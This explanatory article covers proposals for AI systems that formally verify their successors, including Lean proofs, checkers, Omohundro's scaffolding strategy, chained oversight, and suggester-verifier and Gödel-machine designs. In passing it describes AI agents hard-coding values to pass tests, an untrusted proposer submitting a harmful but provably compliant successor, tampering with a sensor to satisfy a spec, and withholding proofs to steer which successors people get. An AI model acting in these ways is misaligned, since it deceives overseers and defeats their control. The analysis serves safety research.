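# Using successively stronger AI systems to formally verify their successors

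## Formal proofs, provers and proof checkers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program or chip, does what an exact description requires. Engineers have used it on processors, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, notes that Intel adopted formal verification after a division error in its Pentium chip cost the company $475 million. Some researchers want each AI system to help verify the one that replaces it. This plan needs only a few ideas from logic, and a two-line program can illustrate most of them.

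### A small program and its proof

The program doubles a whole number, and the claim is that its output is always even. Such a claim, written in an exact logical language, is a specification, the formal statement of what a system must or must not do. A formal proof is a derivation in the same kind of language, and a program can check each of its steps. The version below adapts an exercise from Northeastern University's *Lecture 21* and uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them.

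```lean
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

inductive IsEven : Nat → Prop where
  | zero : IsEven 0
  | addTwo (k : Nat) (h : IsEven k) : IsEven (k + 2)

theorem double_isEven : ∀ n : Nat, IsEven (double n)
  | 0     => IsEven.zero
  | n + 1 => IsEven.addTwo (double n) (double_isEven n)
```

The first block is the program. Doubling 0 gives 0, and doubling n + 1 gives two more than doubling n. The second block defines "even": 0 is even, and if k is even then so is k + 2. The line that starts with `theorem` is the specification (the symbol ∀ means "for every"), and the last two lines prove it by induction. Double 0 is 0, which is even. If double n is even, then double (n + 1) is two more than an even number, so it is even too. Repeatedly adding 1 to 0 reaches every whole number, so the two cases cover them all.

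A program can check the proof by matching symbols. For the first line, it checks that `IsEven.zero` is evidence that double 0 is even. It uses the first rule of `double` to reduce double 0 to 0, then confirms that `IsEven.zero` is evidence that 0 is even. For the second line, it rewrites double (n + 1) as double n + 2. The rule `addTwo` takes a number k and evidence that k is even, and returns evidence that k + 2 is even. Here k is double n, and the evidence is the theorem itself, applied to n. Lean permits a theorem to use itself like this only because n is smaller than n + 1, so the repeated uses eventually reach 0 and stop.

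If a typo changed the program's `+ 2` to `+ 3`, the checker would reject the second line of the proof, because that line would need to supply evidence about double n + 3 but supplies evidence about double n + 2. A rejection shows only that these lines fail to prove the claim. Here the claim is also false, since the faulty program returns 3 for double 1.

### Tests, proofs and what a proof leaves out

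One could also run the program on a thousand numbers and look at the last digit each time, but this settles the matter only for those numbers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that tests can reveal bugs but can never show there are none. He knew that functions with finitely many possible inputs are an exception, because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, one can try them all. A computer that runs a billion tests a second can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number in under five seconds, but it would need about 585 years for a 64-bit number, whereas the two-line proof above covers numbers of any size.

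Tests have a further weakness when the programmer, human or AI, knows what they are. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of a compiler that AI agents built at Anthropic, which contained hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite but would not work more generally. De Moura launched the Lean project in 2013 and so has an interest in formal proof as the alternative, but the argument holds regardless, because for any fixed set of tests someone can write a program that passes them and fails on other inputs.

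A proof covers only what the specification requires. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 meets the specification above, because its output is always even, and the proof is shorter. Excluding that program requires adding a second requirement, that the output equals n + n. Even then, the specification doesn't limit the running time. The doubling program above adds 2 once for every unit of its input, so it takes a billion steps to double a billion, and the proof is just as valid.

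Real software shows the same gap. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for two programs that copied their input and compressed nothing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer then had another Claude agent attack the code. About 105 million runs on deliberately awkward inputs found no memory faults in the Lean code itself. The agent did crash the part that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nothing had been proved, using a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes. It also found a fault in the underlying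 C++ code that every Lean program runs on, which the proofs assume is correct.

Whether a theorem has a valid proof is a separate question from what the theorem means, a distinction made in the Lean reference manual. A machine can answer the first question. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) assigns the second to people, whose remaining job is to check that the formal statement is the one they had in mind.

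### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a proof takes little computation. The checker compares each step in turn with a fixed list of rules, so the time it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof with every step written out. Lean lets the writer leave calculations to the machine. The whole proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be the single word `rfl`, and LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the checker then computes both sides and compares them. A one-word proof can therefore require a long computation.

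Finding a proof has no such limit. In principle, one can list every string of symbols, shortest first, and run the checker on each, which eventually finds a proof if one exists. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10³⁴ strings of length 20, and if no proof exists the search never ends. No one can compute in general how far to search before giving up. Avigad, in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, traces this to Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some"), whether it is provable. A computable limit on the length of the shortest proof would provide such a procedure, since one could simply search up to that limit.

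Some narrow subjects do have a decision procedure. Mojżesz Presburger published one in 1929 for statements about whole numbers that involve addition but no multiplication of one variable by another. Martin Davis programmed it in 1954 at the Institute for Advanced Study, and the program performed poorly but proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Outside such subjects, a search for a proof needs good ideas, and nobody can tell beforehand how many. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) observes that nobody knows how hard a proof is until someone has found it, and that even then a simpler one may exist.

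For example, the Northeastern exercise goes on to compare the rule-based definition of "even" with a function that returns true or false. To show that every number the function accepts is even under the rules, a student naturally tries induction again, going up by one each time. This fails because knowing that n is even doesn't help with n + 1, which is odd. Going up in steps of two works. The checker does not supply that idea, but it checks the new proof as mechanically as before.

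### Provers, checkers and kernels

A prover is anything that finds formal proofs, and a checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) defines an automated theorem prover as a program that takes a statement from the user and either finds a proof or fails. With an interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, the user writes both the statement and the proof, usually step by step, and the program checks them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are interactive theorem provers. The Lean project's introductory tutorial describes the tradeoff between the two kinds. Automated systems are designed for power and speed, but they can contain bugs and often don't guarantee soundness, the property that whatever a system proves is true. Interactive systems require a justification for every step, down to the axioms, which are the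 statements that the logic accepts without proof.

In practice, people combine automated provers with proof checkers. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool picks a couple of hundred possibly useful theorems from the library, sends them with the open problem to outside automated provers, and uses their results to rebuild a proof inside Isabelle, where the usual checks apply. A fault in an outside prover can therefore waste time but cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem. Avigad completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem in Isabelle in 2004. Its last file is 4,000 lines long and calls built-in automation more than a thousand times.

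This works because the only part of an interactive theorem prover that has to be right is the kernel, the small trusted core that performs the final check. De Moura puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines of code, few enough for a person to audit in full. A teaching example in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* has 234. Everything else (search tools, editors, libraries of shortcuts) can be large and unreliable, as long as the kernel checks its output. Errors in checking software do occur. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked.

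A language model can now serve as the prover. It receives the current goal and the available facts, then writes the next step or a whole proof. Lean returns either a new goal or an error message, and the model tries again. Claude did the zlib work this way, with no special training in theorem proving. Others use models to formalize known mathematics. Bernstein (2026) points to a language model's translation of textbook proofs into HOL Light, whose checker has undergone unusually severe audits.

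Proof checkers are attractive for AI safety because their results do not depend on who or what wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that people could therefore use proofs from an AI system whose aims they do not trust, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This holds if the logic is sound and the checker is correct. Lean's manual is more cautious about the software, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive the checker.

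### Successors

A successor is the system that a given system designs, approves or turns itself into. As a modest example from ordinary software, suppose the owner of the slow doubling program wants to replace it with one that computes n + n directly. The old program can serve as the specification. A prover searches for a proof that the two programs give the same output for every n, and the owner installs the new one if the checker accepts the proof. De Moura recommends this method for software in general, where a programmer writes a simple version that is obviously correct and then proves a fast version equivalent to it.

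An AI system can help design a successor without rewriting itself all at once. For example, a language model can write some of the code for training a successor, suggest a change to the next model's structure or pick the data it learns from. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of making verified software into four jobs: discovering the method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They would give AI systems every job except writing the specification, which they want people to do with AI help.

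Equivalence to the old version can serve as the specification for a faster doubling program, but not for a more capable AI system, because nobody wants the new system to give the same outputs as the old one. People have to specify a narrower property that must still hold when everything else changes, such as running only on specified hardware.

In this proposal, one version of which Omohundro calls the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", each AI system helps to produce a formal proof that the next, more capable system satisfies a stated safety property. People build or switch on the next system only if a checker accepts the proof. Otherwise, the current system stays in place.

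## The proposal, its versions and the reasons given for it

### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the strategy in his 2013 journal paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. He argues that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and become more efficient, and that existing computers and networks could not withstand a system that did so without limits. Safer infrastructure would help, but designing it would probably require powerful autonomous systems, which are the source of the danger.

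Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposes building "a sequence of provably-safe autonomous systems" and using them to construct more powerful and less limited successors. The early systems would model human values and forms of government, and construct proofs that their successors are safe. Omohundro compares this to building a stone arch, which is stable only once it is finished. Ancient builders therefore laid the stones on a wooden frame and removed it at the end. The early systems are similarly meant to keep every stage of development safe, including the final one.

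In 2015 Omohundro wrote that the first proofs would have to show that an early system would run only on specified hardware, stay within its allotted resources, not improve itself in uncontrolled ways and not copy itself on its own initiative. These requirements closely match the tendencies he was worried about. They are also practical to specify, because an engineer can state them in terms of processors, memory and network connections without defining harm. He admitted that safety is harder to specify for later systems, which act in the outside world, and he left that problem for later.

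Omohundro expected that the early systems would be available by then and would help a great deal. Psychologists formally introduced positive psychology, the study of human strengths, only in 1998, and he thought that defining human virtues exactly would take much more research. If the early systems get these definitions wrong, a later proof can be valid but establish the wrong property.

Omohundro insists on proof because he wants people to know that a system is safe before they use it. An AI that learned human morality through rewards might be safe, he says, but it is hard to see how anyone could become sure enough to deploy it responsibly. He wants a very convincing argument first, and holds that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. But an argument about a real machine also has premises about hardware and people that cannot be proved mathematically, so only the reasoning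 from those premises to the conclusion can be a proof.

### Chains of proof, chains of judgment and single layers

An older version does not depend on proofs. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) imagined a self-improving AI far beyond human understanding. At each step, the AI and a series of gradually less intelligent systems, down to people, would check that it was trustworthy. *AGI Chaining*, a wiki page by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, argues that people might never understand the most advanced system, but they can understand and trust the first one, which verifies the next, and so on. In Alex_Altair's earlier draft of the page, each system stays at its own level after producing a successor so that it can still communicate with those below.

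The AIs in Armstrong's chain pass along judgments about trustworthiness. At the top, the most capable AI works out what would follow from a given moral system, and people still decide whether they would accept the result. Armstrong thinks this suits human abilities because people are often hopeless at predicting consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he wrote that his approach reduces the problem of making AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

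A system in Armstrong's chain could back its judgment with a proof, but the design doesn't require one. An untrustworthy system could therefore vouch for an untrustworthy successor, which could vouch for another. In Omohundro's chain, an untrustworthy system would still have to produce a proof that passes the check. According to TerminalAwareness and colleagues, Armstrong would collect diagnostic information and start again if any system turned out to be untrustworthy. If the chain could prevent people from shutting it down, they could only negotiate and hope. Armstrong had no remedy for a break in the chain that nobody noticed.

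Tegmark and Omohundro trace their 2023 proposal to Omohundro's earlier paper, but it works differently. Their rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." The AI systems turn what they have discovered into conventional code, and secure hardware checks the proof and will not run code without one. The hardware applies the same check to every new program, whether a verified system or a stranger wrote it, so trust does not pass from one AI to the next. One verified layer of hardware and checking software is therefore enough in principle. The proposal produces a verification chain, in which each system helps to prove a property of the next, only if people use each approved system to build and verify its successor.

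*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, widens the range of acceptable guarantees. A developer could prove that a system always meets its specification, or that the chance of a violation stays below some number. Where neither proof is available, the developer could offer an estimate of that chance that becomes reliable as computing time increases. All of these guarantees hold relative to a mathematical model of the world, and none depends on how the developer made the AI. This approach also needs only one verified layer. The British research agency ARIA, for example, has a program to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits.

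The paper does describe one step of this kind, in which a deliberately limited AI could help people verify a much more general system. Proving properties of software takes a lot of expert labor, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the limited AI could do much of it. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about the outside world and have no direct way to affect it.

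In this field, "chain" can also mean a stack of verified parts within one system, such as a program that relies on an operating system that relies on a chip, which doesn't require a successor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the word this way when it includes "verification chains from the hardware level upward" among its research goals.

### The argument that only proof will do

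Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will then use it. They add that people without a proof would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

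The first step is correct but matters less in practice than it seems to. If a machine is finite and completely described, one could settle the question without Gödel by listing every state the machine can reach. But 300 bits of memory allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof may therefore exist but be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one does not show that the system has a flaw. Similarly, a flaw may exist but be too hard for an attacker to find.

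The practical case therefore depends on whether provers can find proofs of manageable length. Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic because AI provers could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, in 2022, up from 56.5% in 2020. More recent evidence comes from *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a former Caltech professor's account of his own AI-assisted project, in which a kernel checked every mathematical claim. He reports that when AI does the work, machine verification is no longer an extra burden but essential to productivity. This is encouraging, but it is only one project, assessed by the person who ran it.

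### Why small steps, and why errors add up

The basic reason for involving AI in verification is that people cannot inspect a system much more capable than they are. Testing only partly makes up for this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A more capable system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

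A chain of AI systems replaces one very large gap in ability with many small ones. People verify a system they can understand, and that system helps verify one slightly beyond them. But every step is another chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of letting a fault through. The chance that 50 steps all go well is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one fault is about 39.5%. That chance passes 50% at 69 steps and reaches 99% before step 500. To keep the total risk over 50 steps to 1%, each step would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000.

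The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. It stays at 1% if all the steps share a single flaw, so that they fail together or not at all, and reaches 50% if the faults never occur together. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of multiplication in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to study chains of AI overseers that don't use proofs. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, then estimated a chain's success rate. When the final system was 400 rating points above the first overseer, a gap at which the higher-rated player normally wins about ten games in eleven, the estimate ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. The top figure is for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The researchers measured only single steps, in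 simplified games, and warn that the steps of a real chain may affect one another.

Formal proof changes the calculation because it removes mistakes in the reasoning from the axioms to the conclusion. The checker may still contain a bug, but if the whole chain uses the same checker, the risk of that bug doesn't accumulate over 50 steps. If there is a 1% chance of such a bug and nothing else can go wrong, the risk to the whole chain is at most 1%, however long it is.

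Errors in the specifications can still add up. In the Scaffolding Strategy, each successor is less limited than the last, so people have to keep writing new specifications. If each new specification has an independent 1% chance of leaving out something important, the chance that at least one of them does so over 50 steps is again 39.5%. Proofs therefore do most to prevent errors from adding up when the property to be proved stays the same from one system to the next.

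### Checking what one could not have found

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weak system can help approve a stronger one. It doesn't have to match the stronger system's ability, as long as the stronger system can write out its reasons in a form the weaker one can check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people would not need to understand the successor or the proof, only the few hundred lines of code that check the proof.

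### The cost of going slowly

TerminalAwareness and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of Armstrong's chain. Each system can improve on its predecessor only as far as the predecessor can still understand it. Supervision at every level takes time, and each restart begins from a system simple enough for people to understand. Alex_Altair adds that it is inefficient to require consent from the bottom of the chain before the top may act. Armstrong himself thought the chain was unlikely to lead to anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from the values people hold now.

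Armstrong was willing to accept this. In 2008 he wrote that the aim was a suitably great outcome that didn't kill anyone, not the ideal one, and that the procedure would still work if the top AI had limited intelligence. If the chain stalled, people would at least have done some safe research. They could then stop, or go ahead with a system they had no reason to trust.

Proofs remove one of these limits. If the predecessor only has to check a proof about its successor, it doesn't need to understand how the successor works, so a step can be as large as the provers can handle. But proving costs money, and a competitor who skips it will move faster. Tegmark and Omohundro respond to the cost by noting that the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, and asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion of that, or $50 trillion. This may persuade humanity as a whole, but it gives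 a single company little reason to pay if its rivals won't.

For that reason they want global standards that require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure it runs only code that comes with a safety proof. They compare this to drug regulation, under which a company must convince officials that a drug is safe before selling it. Such a rule would remove the advantage of skipping the proof only if it covered nearly all such hardware. Without the rule, I think the objection about cost is the harder of the two to answer in practice.

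### Deceiving a weaker verifier

The other objection is that small steps won't help if deceiving is easier than detecting deception. An intelligent person often can't tell whether a less intelligent one is lying, especially about private thoughts and intentions, where there is little outside evidence. If even the more intelligent party can't reliably detect lies, a system is unlikely to catch a more capable successor deceiving it. Stronger systems might then be able to verify that weaker ones are trustworthy, but not the reverse.

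This is a serious problem for chains of judgment, and the answer probably varies with the task. Engels and colleagues found that greater general ability helped the judge in a debate but did little for the debaters trying to persuade the judge. When one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, greater ability helped the hider more. Their calculations suggest that dividing the gap in ability into more steps tends to help when the overseer has the advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that a single step is usually best when the opponent has the advantage.

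One can also make a judge harder to deceive without asking for a full proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a language model and must decide whether to accept its answer. The decision depends only on whether the answer passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The model's answers can influence what the person asks next, so that limit has to hold however the conversation has gone. A formal proof avoids this difficulty because the rules for checking it are fixed in advance and nothing in the proof can change them.

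So a checkable proof answers the objection for the property it proves, as long as the checker is sound. For example, the checker will reject any supposed proof of a false claim about the successor's memory use, however clever the argument.

But a dishonest system can still mislead people without proving anything false. Suppose the specification requires a successor to run on approved hardware and stay within a memory limit. A vast number of programs meet it, including some that give subtly harmful advice. The proposer, the untrusted part of the system that offers a successor together with a proof, chooses which program to submit, so it can pick a harmful one and give a valid proof that it meets the specification.

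A stricter specification would rule out more harmful programs, but people may need help to write it. In the Scaffolding Strategy, early systems do some of that work by modeling the human values that later specifications are supposed to protect. No checker can confirm that such a model is good, so people have to judge it themselves, with advice from a system that may understand the subject better than they do and could be deceiving them.

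## How one system approves the next

At each link of a verification chain, one system decides whether another may take its place. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) divides that decision between two programs. The suggester, which can be large and sophisticated, makes a proposal and supplies a proof. A simple verifier checks the proof and is the only one of the two programs that people have to trust.

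### One approval, step by step

In pseudocode, their design comes to this:

```
choose_command(suggester, observation, default):
    command, proof = suggester(observation, default)
    if verify(observation, default, command, proof):
        return command
    return default
```

The suggester receives the system's current observations and its default command. It returns a command and a proof that this command is no worse than the default. The command can be an ordinary action, such as opening a valve, or an instruction to install a new version of the whole system. If the verifier accepts the proof, the system carries out the command. Otherwise it carries out the safe default, which is usually to continue unchanged.

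The verifier must work out for itself which statement the proof has to establish, so it receives the observation, the default and the command. If it accepted a proof of any statement the suggester chose, the suggester could attach a valid proof that 1 + 1 = 2 to a dangerous command. The suggester needs a time limit, because the verifier never runs if the suggester never finishes. The suggester must also run somewhere it cannot alter the verifier. The default has to be acceptable for as long as it might last, because a weak or dishonest suggester can make the system fall back on it every time.

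### A tank controller and its successors

Suppose a controller must keep the level in a tank at or below 100 units. At each step it either leaves the drain closed, which adds 5 units, or opens the drain, which removes 5. It opens the drain when the level exceeds a threshold t. The current controller uses t = 90, and a proposer wants to raise the threshold so that the tank can hold more. The specification is that from any level up to 100, the next level is also at most 100. In Lean, the proof for t = 95 is short:

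```lean
def newLevel (t level : Int) : Int :=
  if level > t then level - 5 else level + 5

theorem safe_95 (level : Int) (h : level ≤ 100) :
    newLevel 95 level ≤ 100 := by
  unfold newLevel
  split <;> omega
```

The proof uses `split` to separate the two cases and `omega` to do the arithmetic, which is simple enough for Presburger's procedure to handle. If the level is above 95, the drain opens and the level falls to at most 95. Otherwise, the drain stays closed and the level rises to at most 100. Each step ends at or below 100, so the next one starts there too, and the tank never overflows.

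With t = 97, a level of 96 does not exceed the threshold, so the drain stays closed and the level rises to 101. This controller therefore violates the specification. A sound checker will reject any proof the proposer submits, and the controller with t = 90 stays in place.

The t = 97 controller would be safe in a tank that started empty. The level would always be a multiple of 5, so it would rise from 95 to 100 and drain again. A proposer could prove this narrower claim, but the checker would still reject the controller because the specification covers every starting level. People could relax the specification to cover only tanks that start empty, but the tank's safety would then depend on nobody adding an extra unit.

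A controller with t = 10 meets the specification easily and keeps the tank almost empty. Kumar and Fallenstein's requirement that a command be no worse than the default would exclude this controller if "worse" depends partly on how full the tank is. They also mention a minimum level of performance that can ratchet up as the system replaces itself.

### From one approval to a whole chain

Induction extends the guarantee from one replacement to any number of them. The property proved at each step is that the system keeps the tank at or below 100 and uses the original approval step, including its checker.

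People establish this property for the first system. Suppose the current system has it. If the checker accepts no proof, that system stays in place and keeps the property. If the checker accepts a proof, the successor keeps the tank at or below 100, because the checker is sound. Comparing the text of the two programs confirms that the approval step is the same. The successor therefore has the property too, and the same argument applies to whatever replaces it.

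The induction fails without the second part. For example, a successor with t = 95 whose checker accepts everything controls the tank well, but it will install a t = 97 controller as soon as someone offers one.

The successor must also start in a state that its proof covers. The outgoing controller leaves the tank's level somewhere at or below 100, and the proof for t = 95 covers all of those levels. A proof that covered only an empty tank would not apply if the tank were not empty at the handover.

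*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes the same arrangement for an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. The system requires a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, and checks that the update either keeps the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. People have to show just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

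### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) had earlier combined the proposer, the checker and the successor in one program. A Gödel machine starts with a proof searcher and software for dealing with its environment. The searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine's software, each paired with a proof about that program, looking for a proof that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software unchanged. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

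The searcher can build a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. None of them can add a line that doesn't follow, so the machine doesn't need to check the finished proof separately. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment and the utility function. Another instruction tests whether the latest line has the required form. If it does, and the time the theorem specifies for the switch hasn't passed, the instruction transfers control to the rewrite.

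Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is "globally optimal" relative to the utility function and searcher the machine began with, assuming the axioms are consistent. Leaving the software alone means continuing to search, so the utility of doing so already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A rewrite that provably beats leaving the software alone therefore also beats waiting for a better one.

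He gives a similar answer to the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. Utility covers the machine's whole remaining life, so the machine would make the first change only if it could prove that the change was useful, counting all the changes that followed from it. But if the new software also acts on proofs, the old software has to reason about whether it can trust those future proofs, and logic limits how far it can do that.

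The Gödel machine's drawback as a safety design is that it protects only what its utility function values. If the function rewarded stored water and penalized spills too lightly, the machine could prove an overflow useful. It may even replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. In an environment that rewards repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher. A verification chain instead treats safety as a separate requirement, which no gain in performance can outweigh.

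The machine may also take far too long to find its first proof. Its initial searcher tries proof-writing programs in turn and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber shows that this is at most a constant factor slower than the best method, but with the simplest way of sharing out time, that factor grows exponentially with the length of the program that writes the proof. He hoped the machine would reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite was useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which replaces the proofs with tests, calls it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes are beneficial.

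### Amin's gated reflection

Programming languages offer a smaller setting for trying the same idea. Some languages let a program inspect and change the rules by which it runs. This ability, called reflection, makes programs very hard to reason about. In one such setting, Mitchell Wand showed that two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables, so even replacing 1 + 2 with 3 could change what a program does.

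Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that reflection becomes manageable if every change must come with evidence. Her pattern has three parts. The substrate is the system to be changed, the gate is a small trusted test, and the proposer is a person, a language model or a search program that offers a change with the evidence the gate requires.

Her main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. The rule for applying a function at one level is ordinary data at the level above, so a program can overwrite it. The gate allows the change only with a Lean proof that the new rule is a "conservative extension" of the old one, meaning every call that already worked still gives the same result.

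In this language, the function comes first inside the parentheses, so `(+ 1 2)` gives 3. Amin's gate accepts a change that lets a number come first and multiply whatever follows it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6 and no proof of conservative extension can exist.

Each approved version agrees with the one before it wherever that one gave a result, so after any sequence of approved changes, the last version agrees with the first wherever the first gave a result. The accompanying Lean code, *lean emerald*, includes a theorem about every state the tower can reach through approved changes. However, a conservative extension can never correct a mistake. If the original language had given 4 for `(+ 1 2)`, the gate would have blocked the repair.

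To allow such a repair, someone would have to change the gate's policy, the rule that determines what it admits. In Amin's design, each gate's policy sits one level up in the tower, and a program can modify it only through the gate at that higher level. An independent kernel continues to check the proofs as policies change.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

The suggester-verifier design gives the same guarantee for every possible suggester, because the system only ever outputs the default or a command whose proof has passed the check. The suggester could be a saboteur, a random symbol generator or an AI far more capable than the people who use it. emberian's *svenvs*, a personal software project that apparently has had no independent review, builds this generality into its theorems. The AI appears in them only as a variable that can stand for any program, so the proofs don't depend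 on how it works or what its goals are.

This is why Tegmark and Omohundro can assign the search for proofs to powerful AI systems that people don't trust. It also lets people replace the prover with a better one at any time, without proving anything about the new one. The prover is the part that most needs to become more capable as successors grow more complex, and it can do so while the trusted base stays the same.

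A valid proof about a system's own choice can still mislead the system. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that some action is best, and otherwise decides for itself. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a theory of how such agents should choose.) A malicious proof searcher makes this agent fail by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

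The trick relies on the fact that, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and will take the $5. Then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof that uses this statement makes the $5 look better, so the agent takes the $5, which makes the statement true.

The tank specification avoids this problem because it concerns only what the successor does at each level. Schmidhuber's theorem compares two choices, but it seems to avoid the problem too, because it explicitly describes the machine's state under each. The requirement that a command be no worse than the default needs similar care, since it compares something the system will do with something it won't.

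### What the earlier systems contribute

Earlier systems can find proofs and also design successors that are easy to verify. For the tank, an AI might replace a complicated controller with a threshold rule whose safety takes two lines to prove. The checker determines whether the design meets the specification, but because the AI picks the design, people still rely on the AI for everything the specification leaves open.

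The AI can also withhold the proof for a successor it knows is safe. The old system then stays in place, and people can't tell whether the AI withheld a proof or failed to find one. Withholding a proof doesn't make the tank overflow, but it gives the AI some control over which successors people get and when. Repeated failures to submit a proof might also persuade people to relax the specification.

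Trust matters much more when an AI drafts the specification. Suppose it writes that the level *reported by the sensor* must never exceed 100. A successor could satisfy this by interfering with the sensor, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein considered proofs about AI systems premature because the specifications were still unclear.

The same applies to the proof's premises about the world. The tank proof assumes that a closed drain adds 5 units. If it really adds 6, the controller with t = 95 lets a level of 95 rise to 101, even though the proof contains no error. People who got the figure from an AI are relying on that AI, but here they can at least measure the flow themselves.

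### Fixed and replaceable checkers

So far, the induction has relied on every successor keeping the original checker. This restricts successors little at first, because a better controller or prover can use the same checker as the old one. But successors also inherit the checker's faults. If someone discovers a bug, no successor can repair it, because the approval step rejects any change to the checker. People would have to intervene from outside the chain, as they would if a successor's safety proof needed axioms that the checker doesn't accept.

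Fallenstein and Kumar therefore consider a more general mechanism, which allows an update to change the checker if a proof shows that the update, including any new replacement mechanism it contains, is safe. They write Safe(n, v) for the claim that system v and any updated versions it permits behave safely for n updates. The successor with t = 95 and a checker that accepts everything satisfies Safe(0, v) because it controls the tank properly, but it fails Safe(1, v) because its first update could be the t = 97 controller.

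The goal is to show Safe(n, v₀) for the initial system v₀ and every number n. People first prove Safe(0, v₀) by verifying everything except the replacement mechanism. For the inductive step, Safe(n + 1, v₀) holds if Safe(n, v) holds for every v the mechanism could admit. The mechanism admits v only with a proof that Safe(n, v) holds for every n. The induction therefore works if everything the mechanism accepts as proved is true.

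People can justify that last assumption once, from outside, as long as the checker stays fixed. If the checker can be replaced, each system has to justify the assumption again for its successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot do this in general for a logic as strong as its own.

Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own checker, avoids the problem by requiring a proof that the old checker could already prove every statement the new one can. If the old checker was sound, the new one must be too, and the old one never has to prove its own soundness. The new checker may be much faster, for example because it accepts a long routine calculation as a single step, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would allow it to use a stronger logic.

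emberian draws the line in a similar place. The project claims to prove that a system can safely swap its kernel while running if and only if the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one, and that the limit from Löb's theorem applies only when the new logic is stronger. It has not carried out such a swap on a running system.

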